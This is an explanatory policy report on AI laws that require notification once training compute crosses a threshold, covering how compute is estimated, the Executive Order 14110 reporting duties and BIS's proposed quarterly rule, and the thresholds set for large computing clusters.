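# Notification and registration duties triggered by AI training compute

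## Compute thresholds and what a notification duty asks for

Some AI laws require a company to notify a public authority about a model once its training uses more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is called a compute threshold, and the requirement is called a notification duty. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets it at 10^25, a tenth of that. Other laws and proposals put developers on a register or have the owners of large groups of AI chips declare those chips.

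Lawmakers who start by requiring information from companies usually do so because they lack it. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench policies that do not work by acting early, or leave society exposed by waiting. California responded by requiring companies to disclose evidence that later rules could draw on. A notification duty is a smaller step in the same direction, since the government initially learns only that a model exists and who is building it.

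### Measuring training compute

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them as the model processes text split into short pieces called tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, nearly all of which are floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part.

The total number of operations in a training run is easy to confuse with the machine's speed, the number it performs per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 5,000 such chips would take ten or eleven weeks to reach 10^25 operations. In practice they would take longer, because real training runs fall well short of a chip's top speed. Laws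 on computing clusters (many chips joined by fast networking) use operations per second (OP/s), because a cluster has a speed whether or not anyone is training on it.

Nobody needs to inspect the chips to estimate the total. The standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting operations. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters therefore needs about 6 trillion operations per token, so it reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 17 trillion. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters and some 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation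 that tracks AI trends, gives the same figure. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only that fraction goes into the formula. If a tenth of the trillion parameters are active, the model reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens instead of 1.7 trillion.

The formula doesn't specify which training to count. Developers first run a long "pre-training" phase on bulk text and then refine the model. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance describe that phase, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. Outside developers also repeatedly fine-tune the same model, and each would have to measure the compute again. A recital of the EU AI Act instead includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The 1% figure is now outdated, because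 developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training than they did when Heim and Koessler wrote. The choice of counting rule matters only for models near the threshold, where it decides whether the company must notify the government.

### What each duty asks of a company

A law can attach very different demands to the same threshold.

| Duty | What the company does | What the authority can do with the result |
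|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tells the authority that a model, training run or cluster has crossed the threshold or will cross it | Learn that it exists and whom to ask about it |
| Registration | Joins an official list and usually renews its entry | See who is active, notice a lapsed entry and, where the law makes registration a condition of operating, stop a company that has none |
| Continuing reporting | Supplies set information at intervals or after certain events | Follow changes, compare companies and check one statement against another |
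| Safety duty | Acts on the risk, for example by testing the model, reducing its hazards or securing its weights (the file of trained parameters) | Judge whether the work is good enough and demand more |

Suppose a company plans to train the trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. A notification duty would require it to send in a calculation it already made when budgeting for the chips. A safety duty could require months of testing and change what the company releases, or when. The recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) are among the more demanding: independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.

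The duties also differ in how much the authority has to know. An official can check whether a form has arrived without having a view on what makes a model dangerous, so a government can impose a notification duty while it is still learning. Deciding whether a company tested its model well enough takes expertise that few governments had in 2023, and each decision is open to dispute.

### Why compute makes a convenient trigger

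Compute is a single number that a company can calculate from figures it already has. A developer committing tens of thousands of chips to one run plans it in detail, and Heim and Koessler point out that the architecture and the amount of data are enough to estimate the total compute before training starts. User numbers are available only after a model's release, and capability tests need a trained model. Estimates of risk itself would be the ideal measure, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call them "still highly unreliable". A government that wants to know about a model while it is still in training therefore has few alternatives to compute.

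Few companies reach the compute thresholds because training at that scale is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, using a rather optimistic assumption about chip rental and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Universities and most start-ups never spend close to either amount. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25, from only twelve developers.

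Compute is also hard to game. A company can tune a model to do worse on a particular benchmark without making it much less useful, but if it cuts compute while using the same methods, it gets a weaker model, which is presumably less of a worry. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check the figure, because a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. But a developer that trains in its own data centres has no such provider, so the authority has to take its word or send inspectors.

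Heim and Koessler conclude from these features that a compute threshold should serve as an "initial filter" that separates the few models that deserve a closer look from the many that almost certainly do not. Those few then undergo evaluations and risk assessments, which determine the safeguards the company must adopt. The principle is that a cruder measure should trigger a less burdensome and more provisional duty. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautionary safeguards at the compute threshold itself, provided the company can drop any that prove unnecessary. Regulators elsewhere already use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the platforms that must assess their systemic risks.

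This argument supports an initial filter followed by an examination. A law that requires only notification provides only the filter, so the usefulness of the notice depends on whether the authority has the power to ask further questions and staff who can understand the answers.

### The proxy objection

The main objection is that compute is a poor proxy for risk. The computer scientist Sara Hooker made this case in 2024 and warned that fixed thresholds may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler think her critique lacks nuance about what thresholds are for, but they accept much of it. Compute correlates with a model's loss (its average error in predicting text), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. As models grow, they get worse at some tasks and improve in jumps at others. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well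 society can defend itself. As a hypothetical example, if each of the three correlations were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two would correlate at only about 0.5.

Recent models support the objection. xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. Yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes post-training.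 A commenter there guesses that Anthropic's largest models did exceed 10^26 FLOP. Even so, a government relying on a 10^26 trigger alone would have received no notice of several of the year's leading models.

Defenders of notification can draw a reply from Heim and Koessler's rule of proportion. A threshold can catch a harmless model, but if the only consequence is a form, the error costs almost nothing compared with a training run worth millions of dollars. A poor proxy is therefore an adequate reason to require notification, though it would be a bad reason to ban a model or order a year of testing.

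I think this reply is right, but it covers only one of the two errors. When a dangerous model stays below the threshold, it doesn't matter how light the duty is, because no duty applies. The authority receives no notification, and it cannot tell this case from one in which nobody is building anything dangerous. Specialised models are an obvious example. Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing and found none, so a seriously hazardous biological model would probably have escaped both the American and the European general threshold. Heim and Koessler answer that other laws should deal with risks of that kind. Perhaps they should, but then the warning would come from those laws and not from the notification duty.

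If false alarms impose little burden, the natural remedy is to set the threshold lower and accept more of them. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. But a lower threshold shifts the burden to the authority. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as Epoch AI lists above 10^25. Each notice takes a company an hour or a day, but someone in government has to read all of them and work out which ones matter.

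The right compute threshold also changes over time. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But chips are also getting cheaper, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years. This brings smaller companies over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler don't say which way it should move, but they recommend reviewing it regularly. A poorly set threshold can be left in place longer for a notification duty than for a safety duty, but only if it is too low and so covers too much.

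### How many models cross the lines

Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025, so it omits the leading models of 2026. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI cannot confidently rule out that they exceed it. The list covers only publicly disclosed models and does not count refined versions of the same base model separately.

The figures behind it vary widely in quality. Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it gives no number for eight of those ten. Where a developer has disclosed too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of those models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, but the estimate from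 its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, above it. An official trying to identify a company that had failed to notify would face the same difficulty, which is a fair argument for making developers calculate the compute themselves.

The list has one model clearly above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 may also be above that level, but its plausible range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Grok 4 is not on the list, but a separate Epoch AI estimate also puts it above 10^26, bringing the total to two models, or three if Claude Opus 4 is included.

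Forecasters expected those numbers to climb quickly. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of about 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Hardware is unlikely to limit the count. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2025, and that one million would be enough to train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP) at once. But if a leading developer can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, the projection of 30 models by January 2027 may prove too high, and a low count above that threshold would be a poor guide to how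 many powerful models exist.

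## Executive Order 14110 and the US reporting duty for model developers

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of the order told federal agencies to study AI or write guidance, but Section 4.2(a)(i) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from private companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to do so.

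The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required reports on three subjects. Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held each model's weights, and how they guarded them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Whether a company had to report depended on compute, but much of the required content concerned security and testing. Section 4.2 imposed only a reporting duty and did not require companies to run the tests.

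### From a definition to a number

The order defined a dual-use foundation model largely by its abilities. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in many contexts, and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block those tasks. Nobody can apply this definition with confidence before a model exists, so section 4.2(b) required the Secretary to set technical conditions and set two interim thresholds. These were 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences.

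A company above either threshold had to report regardless of what it thought of its model's abilities. The thresholds also counted integer operations, so a company could not avoid them by training in whole-number arithmetic.

The thousandfold gap between the two thresholds separates very different kinds of developer. At their theoretical top speed, 100 Nvidia A100 chips perform 10^23 operations in a little over five weeks, while 10^26 operations in the same time would take 100,000 chips. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs $70 million. At the same cost per operation, a 10^23 run would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

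By contrast, hardly anyone had crossed the general threshold at first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the reporting for the Commerce Department, wrote in September 2024 that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". So in its first year, the duty mattered mainly for models that companies were still planning or training.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS drew its authority to require answers from section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute that allows the President to collect information on industry's capacity to support national defence. According to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, including a study of AI in 1994. Critics disputed whether the section allowed a standing reporting duty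 on AI developers.

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. BIS later called this a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

The survey was meant to show the government who was building large models, but BIS's survey regulations contained no automatic reporting, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains. A company had nothing to answer until BIS sent it a survey, so the survey would have missed any developer BIS didn't already know about. In January 2024 this gap was probably small, because few companies could pay for a 10^26 run and most of them were well known.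 It would have widened as such runs became cheaper.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described a broader requirement. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported, on the day BIS issued the survey, her remarks at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that the administration would use the DPA to make companies disclose models trained with large amounts of computing power. *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* quotes her as saying that companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model". A single survey could not achieve that, so BIS would have had to repeat it or write a rule.

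The White House adviser Ben Buchanan told Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But section 4.2(a) gave officials no power to hold back a release. Companies also had no common standard for their tests yet, so officials would have struggled to compare results across companies.

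BIS's later proposal described the survey's subject and recipients but did not reproduce its questions. A comment on that proposal from the software trade association SIIA (2024) gives some idea of them. SIIA wrote that the benchmarks the survey collected were imperfect and would need to change. It also wanted room for explanatory answers about safeguards that a company adds to an application rather than to the model, the idea of a "pause" in development or deployment, and the role of outside evaluators, who in SIIA's view seldom decide whether a model is fit for release. If SIIA described the January questionnaire accurately, BIS was already asking about companies' internal safety decisions as well as the size of their training runs.

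### The proposed quarterly cycle

On 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule that would have turned the survey into a standing duty to report without waiting for a questionnaire. The duty would have covered American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including the organisations' foreign branches, as well as anyone located in the United States. They would have had to email BIS every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. A parallel duty would have applied to anyone acquiring a large computing cluster. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a company that failed to report risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a prison sentence of up to a year. The fine is trivial next to the cost of a 10^26 run, so deterrence would have had to come mostly from the threat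 of prison.

The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), set a deadline for each step. The last column of the table shows these deadlines for a company that decides on 16 April to train a model and begins on 1 May, assuming BIS replies to every message the same day.

| Step | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company emails a notice of its runs | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October | 15 July |
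| BIS sends questions and the company answers them | 30 days | 14 August |
| The company completes any answers that BIS finds incomplete | 14 days, as many times as necessary | 28 August |
| The company answers any clarifying questions | 7 days, unless BIS grants an extension | 4 September |

This company decides one day after the April notification date, so BIS first learns of the run on 15 July, 75 days after training began. If training takes 90 days, it ends on 30 July, when the company still has two weeks to answer the first set of questions. If the company had decided two days earlier, its April notice would have reached BIS 16 days before the run started.

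Most large runs would probably have been reported earlier than this, because companies plan them well ahead and the duty applied to plans. A run scheduled for 15 October would have appeared in the notice of 15 April, six months in advance. But BIS left a weakness in the duty by not defining what counts as a plan. A company might budget for a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, and decide halfway through to extend it to 1.2 × 10^26. It could then cross the threshold between two notification dates without breaking any rule.

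Arnold & Porter (2024) reads the proposal as requiring each notice to cover the past quarter as well as the next six months. On that reading, a short run that began and ended between two notification dates would still have had to appear in the next notice.

A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this to BIS for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting. If its last notice had been due on 15 July 2025, for example, its seventh confirmation would have been due on 15 April 2027. Because a confirmation was due each quarter, BIS would have known to ask why if a former developer missed one.

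Several organisations concerned with AI risk wanted faster or additional reports. Future of Life Institute (2024) asked BIS to make companies disclose unforeseen system behaviour within a week of discovery. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* proposed extra reports on significant unexpected developments and a schedule based on the typical length of a large training run. That would have dealt directly with the July example. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* suggested a voluntary channel for employees and third parties. Of these additions, only this channel would have given BIS a source other than the company itself.

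### Which training would have counted

The order's interim threshold applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the rule BIS proposed applied to a "training run" above that amount. BIS defined training as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, expressly including fine-tuning, but did not explain when two such processes form one run. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the order's threshold, with a total of 1.2 × 10^26, but might not exceed the proposed rule's if each phase counted as a separate run. This ambiguity would matter more now than in 2024 because developers use more compute in later phases.

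The trade association CCIA (2024), which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, complained that the definition was unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that did not count. CCIA and SIIA both wanted a common method of measuring compute, based on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. BIS had already specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in the standard formula of six operations per parameter and token. If companies could have counted the pair as one, a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would have counted as 8 × 10^25 and been exempt from the duty.

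BIS left biological models out of the quarterly cycle. It kept the 10^23 threshold for them but wrote that a separate survey would cover them, without giving a date. Developers of biological models would therefore still have had to wait for a questionnaire, although they were the developers BIS was least likely to know by name.

The order also required the Secretary to update the thresholds regularly. BIS expected more companies to cross them as the technology advanced, but noted that updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities", which implies that it was considering raising the threshold.

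### How much work it would have been

BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. If there were 15, each would spend about 83 hours a quarter, or 333 hours a year, which is roughly two months' work for one full-time employee.

By BIS's figures, 333 hours is the minimum for each company, not the maximum, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) assumed. If fewer companies had to report, each would have had a larger share of the same 5,000-hour total. With five companies, each would have needed 1,000 hours.

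SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber all thought the estimate too low, and CCIA wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. The Chamber gave the most specific reason: a report would need input from the teams that run the computing infrastructure, build the models and test them, from the staff who forecast customers' demand for compute, and from the lawyers who advise them all. This is plausible, because although the calculation that triggers the notice is simple, answering the questions about security and testing would have needed people from across the company. None of the three associations offered its own figure, so the size of the error remains a matter of opinion.

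At an assumed $200 an hour, 333 hours of work would cost about $67,000, or about 0.1% of a $70 million training run. Even if the work took ten times as many hours, it would cost only about 1% of the run. A stronger objection is that reporting takes the time of a few specialists, whom a company cannot easily replace by spending more.

The associations mainly asked to report less often. SIIA and CCIA wanted to report once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted to report once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer BIS's questions instead of 30. Bullock reports that Anthropic also asked for two reports a year and more time to answer, and that OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. According to Bullock, none of the leading developers objected to mandatory reporting itself.

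Less frequent reports would have given BIS much less warning. With notices due only in April and October, the company that began training on 1 May would have sent its first notice 167 days into the run. With one notice a year, each April, the delay would have been 349 days, long enough for the company to train the model, release it and start on its successor. An annual notice would also have needed a longer forecast, since one covering six months from April ends in October.

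A better way to save work was to shorten reports when nothing had changed. CCIA proposed that a company simply confirm that a model or cluster it had already reported was still in operation. BIS seems to have wanted something similar, because in the introduction to its proposal it promised "a simple notification" for companies whose information had not changed. But the draft regulation provided a short form only for companies with no reportable activities. SIIA and the Chamber asked about the same gap, and BIS could have closed it by adding one sentence and kept the quarterly schedule.

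### Confidentiality and data security

The answers would have included training plans useful to a company's competitors and security details useful to anyone trying to steal its model weights. BIS promised to treat all the answers as confidential under section 705(d) of the DPA, which forbids the government from publishing or disclosing such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

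That did not satisfy the trade associations. SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber wanted assurance that nobody could obtain the reports through public records requests under the Freedom of Information Act. They also worried about theft. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, yet proposed to receive the quarterly notices by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment does little good if the sender emails the password separately, because an intruder in the recipient's inbox then has both. It suggested using a secure portal like one the federal cybersecurity agency already used, and storing the information in an isolated system.

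The objection was sound, but it applied mainly to the notices. BIS had not yet decided how companies should send their detailed answers and planned to specify this in later instructions. It could have moved both the notices and the answers to a secure portal without changing what companies had to report.

Other commenters were concerned with who in government would see the answers and why. MIRI recommended several tiers of confidentiality, with the tightest protection for the most sensitive material. OpenAI, according to Bullock, wanted BIS to use the information only to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", a phrase from the order, but BIS intended to use it more widely.

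### What the government learned

The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes the companies' answers in one sentence. Companies had told the department about the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters capable of such training. The department did not name the companies or disclose how many had answered, what the tests had found, or any decisions officials had based on the answers. BIS's proposed rule and its press release also omit these details.

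The sentence shows that companies answered the BIS survey on all the main subjects, which gave the government some information about training plans that developers do not normally publish. It does not show whether that information was complete or accurate. Officials may also have known some of it already, because leading developers were sharing some safety information voluntarily.

BIS's estimate of the number of companies is another clue, but an ambiguous one. More than seven months after the survey, BIS publicly gave only a range, "between zero and 15". It may have kept the range wide to protect respondents, because in such a small industry an exact count could reveal who was planning what. Or the answers may have left BIS unsure. When BIS stated that 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of virtually all models in use, it cited a public list from Epoch AI instead of its own survey,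 which confidentiality could also explain.

BIS said in the proposal that it would use the answers to judge whether the government should encourage the development of particular models, whether defence contractors could rely on the models, and which ones were secure enough for military products. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. A well-informed official could act on these questions, but BIS gave no example of anyone having done so.

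The closest thing to evidence that the government used the AI survey is July 2024 Senate testimony by Thea Kendler, the BIS official who later signed the proposed rule. She said the bureau's confidential DPA surveys informed its export controls and the government's wider approach to national security. Her opening statement, printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026), discussed such surveys in general and did not mention the one on AI. The AI survey may have informed export controls on chips, for example, but her statement does not show this.

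Kendler also asked the senators for more money and for authority to bring technical experts into BIS temporarily. Such expertise would have affected how much the bureau could learn from the answers, since a description of how a company protects its weights is useful only to someone who can spot what is missing. Bullock supported the rule partly because, by collecting information regularly, BIS would learn which questions to ask and how to interpret the replies. A pilot survey could have begun that process, but BIS would have needed further rounds to test whether it was improving.

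The reporting exercise is hard to judge because Section 705(d) kept companies' answers confidential. Without that protection, companies would have had reason to answer as vaguely as the law allowed, but confidentiality also kept researchers and journalists from checking the answers against other evidence. BIS could have published anonymous totals, such as the number of companies surveyed and the number of runs they planned, although even totals carry some risk when there are so few respondents. The value of the answers therefore cannot be determined from the official statements of 2024.

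### What became of the duty

The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024. Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule soon, unless the next administration changed course. In mid-November, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal. BIS had not adopted it when President Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

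The quarterly duty never took effect because the rule was only proposed, so no company had to send a notice on 15 April or confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing to report. American developers had answered a mandatory survey, and the order had provided for reporting to continue, but the revocation removed the instruction to require it. The revocation did not change the DPA, on which BIS had relied for the survey. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. If Congress had done so, revoking the order alone would not have ended the duty.

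In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. It encourages companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and it expressly rules out licensing or preclearance. An earlier outline had proposed 90 days. Officials can learn more by examining a model than by reading a form, but the new arrangement is voluntary and starts when the model is nearly ready for release. The 2024 proposal would have legally required developers to report such models to BIS, often before training began.

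## Reporting duties for owners of large computing clusters

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 covered large computing clusters as well as model developers. Under section 4.2(a)(ii), as printed in the Federal Register, any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and computing power. This duty applied however the cluster was used, so a cloud company that rented out all its chips and never trained a model had to report its cluster just as a leading developer did.

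### Two definitions of a large cluster

The order's interim definition covered machines that were in a single data centre, were "transitively" connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and together reached a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of these links runs between them, even without a direct connection.

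According to the Federal Register, the rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 kept the figure of 10^20 but specified that computing speed should be measured "without sparsity". It also raised the networking condition to over 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data centre.

The networking condition exists because chips training one model constantly exchange partial results, so a cluster with slow links is poorly suited to training. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, a database of large hardware facilities, notes that some owners build clusters without the networking that the most demanding AI work needs. The proposal's higher figure would have narrowed the duty by excluding clusters with 200 Gbit/s links, which met the order's networking condition, no matter how many chips they had.

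The proposal widened the duty again by dropping the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre. Suppose a company installs 6 × 10^19 OP/s in each of two neighbouring data centres and joins them with a fast link. Neither data centre meets the order's definition, but under the proposal they form one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s. However, the proposal still used the term "data center networking", and BIS did not explain whether a long-distance link between two campuses would qualify.

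The draft regulation had two weaknesses that the order did not. The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, while the draft covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Read literally, the draft would have exempted a company that already owned a finished cluster when the rule took effect, although BIS's introduction suggests that the agency meant to include such owners. BIS also listed four topics that its follow-up questions had to address. All four concerned models, and none mentioned the location or computing power of a cluster, which the order required owners to report. BIS could still have asked about these because the list was not exhaustive.

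### What 10^20 operations per second amounts to

The cluster threshold fits the model threshold of 10^26 operations. At full theoretical speed, a cluster that just reaches it would complete such a run in

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At a more realistic 40% utilisation, meaning the chips average 40% of their theoretical speed, the run takes about 29 days. The threshold therefore covers clusters that can train a reportable model in about a month.

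A cluster at half the threshold, also at 40% utilisation, completes the same run in about 58 days, so a developer willing to wait two months could train a reportable model on a cluster that nobody had to report. An American developer would still have had to report the model, so this gap mattered mainly when the developer was foreign or was hiding the run.

Converting the threshold into a number of chips is harder, because a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centres lists Nvidia's H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 OP/s with 8-bit numbers. The chip runs at half that speed with 16-bit numbers, so reaching 10^20 OP/s takes about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision and about 101,000 at 16-bit.

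Neither the order nor the proposal specified a numerical precision. An owner of 60,000 H100s could calculate 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s at 8-bit precision and report the cluster, or calculate 5.9 × 10^19 at 16-bit and not report it. The words "for AI training" slightly favor the 8-bit figure, since Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. But a company that trained its own models in 16-bit could have defended the lower figure.

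BIS did settle a similar question by excluding sparsity, a feature that lets Nvidia's chips skip some multiplications by zero. Nvidia's data sheets usually give the speed with sparsity, which is double what most work achieves. If owners had used those speeds, about 25,000 H100s would have reached the threshold at 8-bit precision. BIS could have removed the remaining factor of two by adding a sentence that named the precision.

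At least one real site falls in the disputed range. Epoch AI's site data from September 2026 (copy hosted by Globaia, 2026) lists 20,096 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips at a data centre that the cloud company CoreWeave uses in Norway. The chips total 1.005 × 10^20 OP/s at 8-bit precision, half a percent above the threshold, but only about half the threshold at 16-bit precision.

### How many clusters are that large

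The largest sites are now far above the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 of them and gives their capacity in H100 equivalents. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, or about 2.9 × 10^21 OP/s at 8-bit precision, which is 29 times the threshold. If the whole site worked on one training run at 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^26 operations in about 24 hours. The fifth-largest site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta, has 15 times the threshold capacity.

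Several dozen of the sites Epoch AI covers probably exceed the order's threshold of 10^20 OP/s. This is a rough estimate, because Epoch AI does not sort its sites by the order's definition. In September 2026 the sites it covered had combined computing power equal to 13.9 million H100s, enough for at most 275 clusters at the threshold. The true number must be much lower, because the biggest sites have many times the minimum. The 94 sites outside the five largest in the current data average about 120 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment, and CoreWeave's Norwegian site reaches the threshold with 42 MW. Some sites may not count as single clusters, since Epoch AI groups buildings up to about 10 km apart whether or not a network joins them.

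Epoch AI estimates that its data covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. It expects that many of the sites it has not found are below 100 MW, but a site of that size can still exceed 10^20 OP/s.

A fixed threshold would have needed frequent revision. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If BIS had raised its threshold of 10^20 OP/s at that pace from August 2024, the threshold would have reached 1.6 × 10^21 OP/s by December 2026, and only three of the sites in Epoch AI's data would exceed it. If the threshold stayed at 10^20 OP/s, the duty would cover dozens of sites, including many that are small by current standards. This is less of a problem for cluster reporting than it sounds, because a few large companies own most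 clusters and each could report all its sites together.

### What a cluster report adds to a model report

A cluster report can arrive much earlier than a model report. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so an owner who reports a cluster during construction may give the government a year's notice or more. At that point the future user may not have decided what to train. BIS's quarterly notices on models would have covered only the next six months.

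The location and the owner's name also help officials know which buildings to protect against theft of model weights and whom to call in an emergency. Officials can also use cluster reports to check on developers. Suppose a company reports clusters totalling 3 × 10^20 OP/s and, over a 90-day quarter, one training run of 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, its clusters could have performed about 9.3 × 10^26 operations, so the run accounts for only about a ninth of the total. The rest might be work for customers, small experiments or a second large run. Officials could not tell which from these figures alone, but they would know to ask the company how it used the remaining compute.

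Outsiders can already find much of this information. Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and reads the permits that local authorities publish. Colossus 2 is too large to hide, but some sites have no public permits or visible cooling units. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's computing power supply also fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. An error of that size can put a site near the threshold on the wrong side of it. Mandatory reports would be most useful for smaller or harder-to-see sites.

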